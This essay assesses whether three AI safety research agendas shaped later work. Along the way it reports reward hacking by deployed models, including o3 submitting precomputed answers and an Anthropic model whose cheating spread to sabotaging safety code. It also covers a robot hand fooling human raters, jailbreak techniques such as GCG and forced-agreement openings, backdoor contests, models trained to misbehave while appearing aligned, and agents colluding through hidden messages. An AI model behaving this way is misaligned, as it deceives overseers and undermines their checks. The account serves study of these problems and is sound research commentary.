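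The OpenAI study was more clearly a response to a fault in a method the company was using. Gao and colleagues wrote that people had often observed overoptimisation but nobody had measured it carefully. They had also seen models trained with this method produce very long answers where short ones would have been better.

Later papers build on the 2022 results more than on the list. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of one obvious alternative. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the OpenAI study its closest experimental forerunner, and traces the general worry to Norbert Wiener in 1960 and to Leike and colleagues in 2017. *Repairing Reward Functions with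 Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Skalse and colleagues' definition, which it calls "canonical".

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) still cites the list, together with Skalse and colleagues, for the definition of reward hacking. This fits the idea that the list gave the problem its usual name. Having one name for wireheading, Goodhart's law and a boat going in circles was useful because it suggested that a remedy for one might help with the others. But there is little sign that the list led many people to start experiments.

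### Cheating by deployed models

Reward hacking drew far more attention once people could see it in commercial systems. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that recent models had cheated in its tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring software or interfering with the set-up. In one case OpenAI's o3, which was supposed to make a program run faster, found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and submitted it. METR needed to know which successes were real to measure ability, so it would have had to deal with the cheating even if reward hacking had never been on a list.

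Anthropic went further in an experiment it published in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also became more likely to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

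The 2016 list did not cover the possibility that cheating on one task might spread to other kinds of bad behaviour. It treated reward hacking as a fault in the objective, and most of its defences were ways to make the objective harder to exploit. One of Anthropic's remedies left the objective alone and changed what the model was told about it. Researchers studying this spread took their vocabulary from the list, but they came to the question by observing language models.

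Amodei and colleagues correctly predicted that reward hacking would become more common as systems and their environments became more complex. But the accuracy of that prediction is some evidence against the idea that their list steered later work, since visible reward hacking gives researchers a reason to study it even without a list.

### Scalable oversight and its change of meaning

In 2016 scalable oversight was about saving people's time. Amodei and colleagues imagined judging a cleaning robot by how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That judgement would be right, but nobody could provide it for every training attempt. The robot would have to learn mainly from signals that were easier to check, such as whether any dirt was visible, and occasionally use the user's full judgement to find out when those signals were misleading.

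The main proposal for scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a program sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. A program that ignored the attempts whose rewards it couldn't see would learn very slowly, so the challenge was to learn from those too, for instance by training a model to predict the missing rewards. In a harder version, the program would choose which attempts to ask about. The paper suggested testing the idea first on pole balancing, then on Atari video games, and eventually on something like robot locomotion, with a person supplying the rewards.

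A year later Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind did almost exactly that. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the program trained on those predictions. The program learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of what it did.

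This was probably the most important follow-up to the five problems, since companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots. It also closely matches the experiments in the list. But Christiano and Amodei had written the list, and the section on semi-supervised learning drew heavily on an informal essay that one of the list's authors had already published. The list also cites a 2014 study in which a robot learned from direct human feedback. Christiano, at least, seems to have had this project in mind before June 2016, so the list more likely reflected his plans than caused them.

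Researchers in the wider field were also working on reward learning before the list appeared. Toner and Acharya found a steady rate of publication on the topic in the early 2010s, followed by substantial growth in the second half of the decade. Much of this work seemed to be done for reasons other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

The 2017 experiments also showed that human feedback can be easy to get and still be wrong, a difficulty the list's definition did not cover. In one, people taught a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to put itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball. More feedback of the same kind would not have helped, because people watching from that angle could not tell the difference.

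Gao and colleagues later drew the same distinction for language models. Their experiment measured the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. They pointed out that it could not measure a second gap, between the labels and what people really want. A better reward model will not close that gap, because it will only learn people's mistakes more accurately.

From 2018 researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for this second problem. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. The hope is that people can recognize a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if they would never have found it alone. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI system.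 The system learns to imitate the combined answer, and the process repeats with the improved system.

Jan Leike, David Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. They suggested training AI assistants on tasks that people can judge, then using those assistants to help people judge harder tasks. For example, someone who can't check a long technical report alone might be able to with one assistant that verifies the calculations and another that summarises the sources. None of them had co-written the 2016 list.

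By 2022 the new meaning was explicit. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Samuel Bowman and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. Since no such system existed yet, they proposed testing oversight methods on tasks where experts succeed but ordinary people and current models fail. The experts can then judge whether the method worked.

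In the first trial, people consulted an unreliable chatbot while answering difficult exam questions and questions about a long text they had little time to read. They did substantially better than people working alone and better than the chatbot. The result was encouraging, but the chatbot was not trying to mislead anyone. Amodei and Chris Olah, who had worked on the original definition, were among the paper's many authors and so helped to replace it.

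The two definitions cover different research. The list proposed an experiment that hides 90% of a program's rewards, which is a test of learning from costly feedback. It would hardly count under the later definition, because the rewards the program does see are correct. Debate fits the 2016 definition badly, since it is meant for cases where a person might reach the wrong answer even after several hours of inspection. The list came closest to the newer idea when it suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level system gives tasks to systems below it. According to a footnote, the lower systems might not serve the goals of the one above, much as an AI system might not serve ours.

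The change makes counts of papers on scalable oversight hard to interpret. The conference classification has a category for the subject, but most of the safety papers it covers date from 2024 or later. Most of its scalable oversight papers are therefore probably about supervising capable language models, which is not quite the problem the list described. Overman and Bayati's 2026 study, which involves weaker overseers, also addresses the newer problem.

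Some of this work should count as uptake. Feedback that takes people a lot of effort to give and feedback they can't give at all are related problems, and a series of papers with shared authors led from the first to the second. The list gave that series a name and a public starting point. But Christiano and Amodei were involved in so much of the early work that its history is a poor test of whether the list could persuade researchers with no connection to it.

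### Distributional shift

Statisticians and machine learning researchers had worked on distributional shift for years before the list. Amodei and colleagues cited a paper from 2000 by Hidetoshi Shimodaira on covariate shift and a 2009 book called *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Covariate shift is the case in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. If *p*₀ is the training distribution and *p*\* the one the model meets in use, then

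$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the input and *y* the correct output.

Shimodaira's remedy was to weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). Suppose elderly patients make up 10% of a medical model's training data but 50% of the patients it will be used on. Each elderly patient in the training data then counts five times, and each younger one about 0.56 times. This makes the weighted data 50% elderly, matching the patients the model will be used on.

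Amodei and colleagues reviewed the weaknesses of this method. If the training data includes very few elderly patients, the result depends on a few people with very large weights. If the same symptoms point to a different disease in the new hospital, the equation above is false, and nobody can discover this without some correct diagnoses from that hospital. They therefore put equal emphasis on a second aim, that a model should detect when it is performing badly and then act cautiously or request help. They thought little research had explored how a system should respond after detecting unfamiliar data.

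Any separate effect of the list should therefore appear in the second aim. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a large benchmark released four and a half years after the list and presented at ICML in 2021, is a useful test. It contains ten datasets in which the training and test data differ for realistic reasons. In one, a model must find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital it has not seen before. In another, it must identify animals in photographs from new camera traps. In a third, which uses satellite images to classify land use, an example model was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

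WILDS shows that researchers were working on distributional shift but were far from solving it. In all ten datasets, models did much worse on data that differed from their training data, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap. But Koh and colleagues chose only datasets with a large drop in performance, so the benchmark does not measure how common such drops are.

Their reasons for building it came from within machine learning. They call distribution shift a longstanding problem, citing work from 2006 and 2009. Researchers had once used datasets with natural shifts, the earliest cited being from 1993, but most were too small for modern methods. Newer tests often relied on artificial changes, such as recolouring handwritten digits, and a model that handles those may still fail on data from a new hospital. The people who collected the original data had also encountered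 these shifts in their own work.

Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang, who both worked on WILDS, had links to the 2016 list. Amodei and colleagues thanked Finn for helpful discussions, and they discussed a method Liang had developed with Steinhardt for estimating a model's errors without knowing the correct answers. The list therefore had a better chance of influencing WILDS than most other benchmarks. Yet WILDS mainly measures how well a model predicts on new data, the half of the problem that researchers had studied longest. It has no speech dataset, so it does not include the speech-recognition test that the list proposed.

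The list may have had more influence on research into detecting unfamiliar inputs. In October 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel posted a paper that tested a simple detector, which flags an input when the model gives its best guess a low probability. They tried it on images, text and speech, and cited the list for the claim that knowing when a model is wrong matters to AI safety. Their work is much closer to what Amodei and colleagues wanted than WILDS is, and neither Hendrycks nor Gimpel had helped write the list.

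Still, the paper came out less than four months after the list, so the project may well have been under way already, with the citation added to explain why it mattered. Many researchers later used the paper's detector as a baseline for new methods. If the list did steer work on distributional shift, the evidence is most likely to be in their papers. Finding it would mean checking what these researchers had worked on before and why they said they had changed topic.

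## Which parts of Unsolved Problems in ML Safety were taken up, and by whom?

Many of the problems in Unsolved Problems in ML Safety attracted a lot of work after the list came out in 2021, but several were already popular. Dan Hendrycks, the list's first author, and people close to him did much of the work that matches its specific suggestions. He had already tested a simple detector for unfamiliar inputs in 2016. He also directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has promoted the list's problems with prizes, workshops and free computing.

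Nobody seems to have counted the papers on each problem. The best baseline is in the list's appendix, where Hendrycks and colleagues rated how neglected the problems were in 2021. They merged calibration with honesty and backdoors with hazardous capabilities, so they rated 12 problems instead of 14. They put adversarial robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They rated value clarification, unintended consequences and machine learning for cybersecurity as the most neglected, and placed the other eight in between.

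### Problems with a head start

Adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, calibration and backdoors all had an established literature by 2021. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the list, had also co-written a well-known 2017 study of attacks on neural networks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on recognising inputs from unknown categories, and 2017 papers on calibrating neural networks and on planting backdoors in them. They cite eight papers just on calibration for ordinary test data. Work on robustness to rare events had also begun before the list, with WILDS and other tests of realistic data shifts.

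A useful measure of uptake for these problems is whether research moved in the directions the list recommended. On adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted less research on tiny changes to images and more on attacks that people can see or that defenders have not faced before.

Research did move toward the broader definition of attacks. In 2023, researchers including Carlini published GCG, an automatic method for finding a string of characters that makes a chatbot answer a dangerous request. GCG fits the broader definition because the string is visible. The Center for AI Safety, which took part in the work, claims in its newsletter *AISN #28* (2023) that it "created the field of automatic adversarial attacks for LLMs". But the spread of chatbots would probably have prompted this work even without the list.

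On calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that models could express their uncertainty in language. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to do this. Hilton and Evans had given feedback on the list, so they are among the readers it was most likely to influence, but they were working on closely related questions before it appeared.

### Problems that grew afterwards

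Honesty is the clearest example of later growth. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted tests for whether models contradict themselves, and training that rewards models for asserting only what they believe. In 2022 Harsh Raj, Domenic Rosati and Subhabrata Majumdar measured whether language models answer reworded questions consistently. In 2023 the Center published *Representation Engineering*, which described how to make a model lie or be honest by changing its internal activity. But the growth had started before the list came out. Earlier that month, Lin, Hilton and Evans had released TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and Hendrycks and colleagues cited it.

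Screening for hazardous capabilities also grew quickly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* suggested a continually updated set of tests for dangerous abilities. In 2024 the Center and its collaborators released WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Cybench, from the same year, contains 40 professional-level hacking exercises. A Stanford fellow developed it with computer science students, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. By then, governments and companies wanted to know what new models could do, so they would have wanted such tests even without the list.

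On the related problem of removing dangerous capabilities, Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated in their list that a capability that seemed to be gone might only be hidden. *Negative preference optimization* (2024) proposed a way to make language models forget selected material without ruining their other abilities. Another 2024 project, on tamper-resistant safeguards, tried to stop people from undoing the removal by retraining a publicly released model.

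Cybersecurity also attracted work, but much of it differed from the clearly defensive research that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* recommended. Cybench and the later CVE-Bench measure how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did support defensive work, running a contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch software flaws.

Research on proxy gaming, or reward hacking, grew mostly once people saw deployed models cheat.

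### Problems that drew little

Few researchers seem to have taken up the list's ideas about human values. The list proposed models that learn what makes people's lives go well. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) trained models to predict people's emotional reactions to videos, but Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, who both co-wrote the list, also co-wrote that paper. The main example of work on turning values into action is MACHIAVELLI (2023), a set of text adventure games with 13 measures of ethical behaviour, which Hendrycks also co-wrote. Side effects, which the 2021 list covered under unintended consequences, still received some attention. Alexander Turner, who had worked on the problem since at least 2019, presented a new formal definition in 2022.

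The suggestions for value clarification were the most ambitious. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed building a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad, or predict the influence of philosophy papers. There is little sign that anyone built one. The closest project in the 2022 workshop programme was *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, a survey of about 1,000 US workers on how society should settle moral disagreements. In 2023 the Center also paid a dozen philosophers to spend seven months on AI safety, and they wrote 21 papers about AI rather than developing systems that could do philosophy, as the list had proposed.

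Hendrycks expected some of this. The appendix gives value clarification the lowest of three ratings for tractability. He also wrote in a forum comment, posting as Dan H, that honesty and proxy gaming were easier to work on than value clarification.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposed helping institutions with forecasting models and with a system that would suggest to political leaders which questions they should ask. Forecasting seems to have drawn much more work. The paper proposed testing models on past events using only information available beforehand. Hendrycks and Steinhardt helped create the Autocast benchmark, which did this in 2022. A University of Chicago laboratory and the prediction market Kalshi later built a test on live questions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena*, leading models forecast about as accurately as prediction markets.

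### Prizes, workshops and free computing

The Center for AI Safety used the structure of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in several of its programmes. In 2022 its *CAIS Field Building* page advertised three awards at ECCV, a computer vision conference, for research on attacks that are perceptible or that defenders have not foreseen. The Center described both kinds of attack in almost the same words as the paper.

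That December, NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* grouped its topics under the list's four headings. Three of its five organisers, Hendrycks, Carlini and Steinhardt, had written the list. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how they related to catastrophic or existential risk.

Judging by their titles and abstracts, about half of the first 18 posters on the programme concern robustness, and none concerns cybersecurity or institutional decisions. One is about image datasets that contain far more examples of some categories than others, a standard technical problem, and its abstract does not mention safety. The workshop probably gave an audience to some existing research that had not previously been labelled as safety research.

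The Trojan Detection Challenge is a better candidate for work that Unsolved Problems in ML Safety started. The paper proposed a contest in which researchers would act as both attackers and auditors, and the 2022 competition did almost exactly that. Some entrants tried to find backdoors, also called trojans, in over 6,000 neural networks, while others tried to plant backdoors that detectors would miss.

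Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that few people had studied backdoors designed to be hard to detect, and that entrants greatly improved on strong baselines. One co-author, probably a contestant, gave an email address at Exness, an online trading company, and may well have had no reason besides the contest to work on the problem. The Center for AI Safety counted over 125 teams and 3,400 submissions in the 2023 contest, which added attacks on language models.

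Less popular problems carried larger prizes. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised $625,000 for forecasting and $100,000 for recognising morally ambiguous situations, compared with $50,000 for the first trojan contest. The Center reported no results from either of the two larger contests in its 2023 and 2024 reviews, so it is unclear whether the money attracted anyone to these problems.

The Center for AI Safety's computing cluster, which opened in February 2023, is free for safety researchers. By the end of 2024 it had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations, according to the Center's *AISN #45* (2024). In an earlier survey by the Center, 70% of the laboratories that replied said they could not have done their project at its current scope without the cluster. This is unusually direct evidence that the support mattered, but the respondents were receiving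 free computing, and the Center did not report how many replied.

The computing cluster is weaker evidence of the list's influence. Papers that used it include studies of backdoors and jailbreaks, but also *The Reversal Curse*, which showed that a model trained on "A is B" may not learn that B is A. The researchers used the cluster because they needed computers, and they may have chosen their topics without reading the list.

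SafeBench, a competition sponsored by Schmidt Sciences, followed in March 2024 and offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Its categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", a new name for systemic safety. The Center for AI Safety described alignment as building models that "represent and safely optimize difficult-to-specify human values". Unsolved Problems in ML Safety uses the same phrase, except that it says "hard-to-specify". Hendrycks was one of the four judges.

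The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners:

| Main subject | Winning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Hacking, biology and situational awareness | Cybench, CVE-Bench, BioLP-bench, SAD |
| Attacks through text or images given to a model | AgentDojo, JailBreakV |
| Backdoors and hidden misalignment | BackdoorLLM, Poser |

None of the winners measures wellbeing, moral reasoning or help for institutions, although the competition was open to work on all three. Poser closely matches the list's suggestion to plant hidden flaws in models and check whether detectors find them. It contains 324 pairs of models, each with one consistently aligned model and one trained to misbehave while appearing aligned.

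The prize probably did not start all of this work. JailBreakV appeared in early April 2024, less than two weeks after the competition opened, so work on it must have begun earlier. AgentDojo, from Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich, came out that June. Benchmarks released before the launch were ineligible, but a project could have been nearly finished by then. The prize may still have led people to start some of the later entries.

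### How much did the list's authors do themselves?

Nobody has counted this either, and the answer depends on what counts as follow-up. A rough tally covers eight specific suggestions that later projects clearly followed. Hendrycks, one of the list's authors, was also an author of five of the eight projects: the backdoor contest, Autocast, the study of emotional reactions to videos, MACHIAVELLI and WMDP. Other people did the work on consistent answers, expressing uncertainty in words, and planted flaws. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, and the Center's work is easier to find than most because the Center publicises it.

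Their share of all papers on the listed problems must be much smaller, probably well under a tenth, because fields such as adversarial robustness are far too large for four people to account for much of the output. None of the four wrote any of SafeBench's eight winning benchmarks or the first 18 workshop posters, though this is not conclusive, since Hendrycks was a SafeBench judge and a workshop organiser.

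Hendrycks's own projects count as uptake, but like Amodei's work on Safety Gym, they don't show whether the list persuaded its readers. The contests and the cluster reached outsiders, and some may have changed topic as a result, but the prize money or access to computers may have influenced them more than the paper did.

### Work on a problem without progress on safety

In 2024 Hendrycks and several colleagues questioned whether much of the field's work was improving safety. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title refers to presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

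They first gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. They treated any correlation below 40% as low.

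Several results concern problems in the 2021 list. A higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour here:

| Listed problem | Measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Honesty | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Value learning | ETHICS, on recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Values into action | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
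| Calibration | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI, an older set of misleading questions | 81.5% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting GCG attacks | −28.4% |
| Hazardous capabilities | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |

The two calibration figures use accuracy on a single exam-style test in place of the capabilities score. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested were closely tied to general ability. The problem usually lay with the measure rather than the subject, since honesty, calibration and adversarial robustness each have some measures that are closely tied to general ability and others that are not. Both datasets they tested for scalable oversight, a problem from the 2016 list, correlated highly with the capabilities score, at 77.7% and 88.8%.

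Calibration shows how this happens. Suppose a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time. In the version that Ren and colleagues break down, its Brier score, where lower is better, is

$$(a - c)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

The first term measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The second shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that is right 60% of the time, with 60% confidence, scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time, with 80% confidence, scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second model does better on a supposed measure of calibration, although only the first is perfectly calibrated.

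A researcher could therefore work on a listed problem and report a better score after improving only the model's general ability. The list was supposed to avoid this, because Hendrycks and colleagues said they focused on problems that greater capabilities would make worse or that were likely to get harder for other reasons. In 2021, they could support this choice with evidence that larger models repeated more misconceptions. By 2024, more capable models were doing better on TruthfulQA, so that benchmark no longer met their criteria. Hendrycks and Steinhardt had also co-written two of the failing benchmarks, ETHICS and ImageNet-A. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary image-recognition accuracy.

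The main objection is that a safety measure can be useful even if it rises with ability. A method that makes one model more truthful has improved that model, whatever the pattern across 26 different models. Developers of the most capable models may also spend more on safety training, which would make both scores rise together. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work for comparing methods on a single model, but reply that researchers tend to drop such restrictions once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened with early tests of robustness to corrupted images.

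That is a good reason to report the correlation, but not to dismiss every benchmark with a high one. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%, so the cutoff is imprecise. The figures above 80% are much more reliable. Ren and colleagues did not test anomaly detection, backdoors or transparency, which make up much of the list's monitoring section. They also acknowledge that a low or negative correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

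*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later study by several of the same people, shows how honesty could be measured better. It uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. A model fails only if it contradicts those beliefs, so it can be wrong and still pass. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

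## What has followed the 2024 list of challenges for language models?

Researchers have since answered parts of several questions in the list that Anwar and colleagues posted in April 2024. But much of the work closest to those questions came from the list's authors or appeared within weeks of the list. This suggests that the authors knew their field well, but it is weak evidence that the list changed anyone's plans.

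Nobody seems to have published a sample of the list's citations that separates passing from substantive ones. A raw citation count would be even harder to interpret than for the 2016 list, because Anwar and colleagues reviewed work on 18 challenges and an author can cite them for any of many findings. Someone writing about jailbreaks might cite the list only for its remark that safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than a model's original training.

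The numbered questions make one kind of substantive citation easy to recognise, because an author can name the question she is answering. It helps to search for a question's wording as well as its number, because Anwar and colleagues also put the questions on a website that restarts the numbering for each challenge and leaves out question 5.

Without a sample of citations, we can still look at what happened to particular questions. By early 2024, many researchers were working on jailbreaks, a moderate number were studying how models learn from their prompts, and few had worked on safety when several models interact.

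### Jailbreaks

The list has 11 questions on jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in, for example, a web page the model reads, to override the ones it is supposed to follow. Question 115 is about how to measure whether an attack succeeded. Some papers had counted an attack as successful if the model's reply began with particular words. Another used an automatic classifier, and in another the researchers judged the replies themselves. Anwar and colleagues wrote that no standard tests existed and called for some.

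Researchers were already trying to build standard benchmarks before the list came out in April 2024. HarmBench, from the Center for AI Safety and others, came out that February, and JailbreakBench followed in late March. Florian Tramèr co-wrote both JailbreakBench and the list. Neither benchmark was an accepted standard by April, so question 115 was still reasonable. But a 2025 paper that improved on either benchmark would fit the question whether or not its authors had heard of the list.

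Question 124 is more specific. Anwar and colleagues asked whether language models could have "privilege levels", so that the developer's instructions would reliably override the user's request and any web pages the model reads. A model receives all of these as one stream of text, with no firm boundaries. Four days after the list was posted, OpenAI researchers posted *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), for which they had trained a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from outside sources. This closely matches the question, but the work must have begun before the list was posted.

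The most interesting case is question 121, on whether a model can change course after it has agreed to a harmful request. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to start its reply with something like "Sure, I can help", after which it usually goes on to comply. Anwar and colleagues thought this was probably because safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. They suggested training models on replies that begin by agreeing and then back out, or giving models a way to erase what they have written.

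Researchers tried both within six months. In June 2024 Qi, Panda and colleagues published *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in which they trained models on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. That September Zhang, Chi and colleagues published *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, in which they trained models to produce a special signal that discards the reply so far and starts again. This cut one model's rate of unsafe replies from 6.1% to 1.5%.

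None of the list's 42 authors worked on either paper. The June paper came out only eight weeks after the list, so work on it had probably begun before the list appeared. The list is more likely to have steered the September paper, since five months is long enough for a small project. But the list credits the idea of erasing text to a 2023 paper by Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon, and anyone who had read that paper could have applied the idea to jailbreaks. To count this as steering, we would want Zhang and colleagues to say that the list gave them the idea.

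### How models learn from their prompts

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. For example, after seeing a few English words with their French translations, a model can translate the next word without any change to its internal settings. In 2024 there were two main explanations. One was that the model recognises a kind of pattern from its training and applies it. The other was that training has given the model its own learning procedure, which it runs on the examples in the prompt.

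Experiments had shown that small models could run such a procedure on simple problems, like fitting a straight line to data. Even on these problems, researchers disagreed about which procedure the models ran. Question 1 in the list is whether either explanation can account for everything language models learn from prompts.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) bears directly on that question. The researchers trained small models on sequences from a mixture of simple random processes. They could explain the models' behaviour as a competition between four strategies, two that recall processes from training and two that work out the process from the prompt. So each explanation could be right under different conditions, at least in this artificial setting. But Ekdeep Singh Lubana had co-written the list and had already published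 on in-context learning in 2023, so he would very likely have done this work without question 1.

Question 5 is about which kinds of model are universal approximators in context, meaning that someone could make a fixed model compute any continuous function, as accurately as desired, by choosing the right prompt. This matters for safety because a model that can do anything with the right prompt might be impossible to protect fully against jailbreaks.

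In February 2024 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues had shown that a fairly small transformer, the usual design for language models, can have this property. Their proof required specially chosen internal settings and unrealistically long prompts, and did not cover other designs. Anwar and colleagues described those other designs as an open problem with "little to no current work". *Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models*, which Petrov and colleagues posted that June, extended the result to recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time.

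Petrov and his co-author Philip Torr had both co-written the list. To a reader who didn't know this, the result would probably look like a striking success for the list, because few people would have thought of the question and a clear answer arrived in seven weeks. The simplest explanation is that they were already working on the problem and described it in the list, so this counts as uptake but hardly as a case of the list changing what researchers worked on.

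### Several models at once

A list might make the most difference where little research exists. Anwar and colleagues argued that a group of AI systems may be unsafe even if each one is safe alone. For example, two systems that set prices for competing shops could learn to keep prices high. Systems built on the same model could also fail in the same way at the same time, since a jailbreak that works on one will often work on the others.

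Some of the questions on this subject came from the authors' own research. Question 59 proposes tests for collusion that extend a 2024 study by Sumeet Motwani, a co-author of the list, and colleagues. That study looked at steganography, or hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and found that AI agents could come to communicate secretly even when their instructions forbade it.

Researchers unconnected to the list were also starting on the subject. Two weeks before the list appeared, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer posted *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which found that pricing agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. Ten days after the list, Piatti, Jin and colleagues posted *Cooperate or Collapse*, which had groups of agents share a resource, such as a fishing lake. Most models used it up. This experiment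 is close to the test of cooperation in question 55, but it came far too soon for the list to have prompted it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest later work on the subject, and the report sets out its own risks and research directions. Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan also co-wrote the 2024 list. The list cites a numbered section of what seems to be an early version of the report, so the two were being written at the same time.

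Multi-agent safety is still a small subject, with only 45 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference classification. That total does not show whether the subject grew faster after April 2024. If it did, the spread of AI agents would be an obvious explanation other than the list, because people have more reason to study how agents interact when they use several.

### Why so many papers fit

Matching papers to a list with 214 numbered questions is easy. Suppose that each question fits 1% of new safety papers by chance, and that a paper's fit with one question is independent of its fit with the others. The probability that a paper fits at least one is

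$$1 - 0.99^{214} \approx 0.88$$

If there were only five questions and each fit 1% of papers, about 5% of papers would fit at least one. The questions overlap, so a paper that fits one is more likely to fit similar ones, which lowers the figure. But some questions fit far more than 1% of papers. For example, the question of whether "machine unlearning" can remove knowledge and abilities from a language model covers most research on unlearning.

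The numbering also understates how much the list covers. The nine numbered items on interacting models contain 18 separate questions. Item 57 includes a question about how to make agents less prone to correlated failures, one suggested method, and a question about other ways to do it, so any paper on correlated failures would fit. This breadth makes the list more useful to a student choosing a dissertation topic, but much harder to evaluate.

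If 88% of papers would fit the list without any influence from it, finding that a paper fits is almost no evidence that the list influenced it. Even if every influenced paper fit, this finding would raise the odds of influence by only about 14%, which would move a 10% probability to about 11%.

One remedy is to include papers that the list could not have influenced. A researcher could mix safety papers from 2022 and 2023 with others from 2025 and 2026, hide the dates, and have several people judge which papers fit a question on the list. If 80% of the older papers and 84% of the newer ones fit, only the difference of four percentage points could be due to the list. But this comparison could hide a real effect. The list grew out of the literature of 2022 and 2023, so papers from those years should fit unusually well.

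### What a convincing match would need

An answer to an unusual question would be better evidence, but only if a paper is very unlikely to fit the question by coincidence. The conference classification found 1,743 safety papers in 2025 and 2026. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting the question by coincidence, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. At 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 2%. The researcher would also have to choose the question before looking at the papers, because someone who searches for answers to all 214 questions and reports the best match will probably find an impressive one.

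The method suggested in item 57 might be unusual enough that later work on it could be traced to the list. Anwar and colleagues asked whether quality-diversity training, which looks for many good solutions that differ from one another, could stop systems built on the same model from all failing together. Researchers had already combined this approach with language models, but few people would independently think of using it against correlated failures. If a group with no ties to Anwar and colleagues, and no earlier work on quality-diversity training or correlated failures, tested this idea in 2025 and credited item 57, that would be much stronger evidence of the list's influence than a hundred new papers on jailbreaks. Question 60, on "watchdog" agents that look for collusion among other agents, is a weaker candidate because using one AI system to monitor another was already a common idea.

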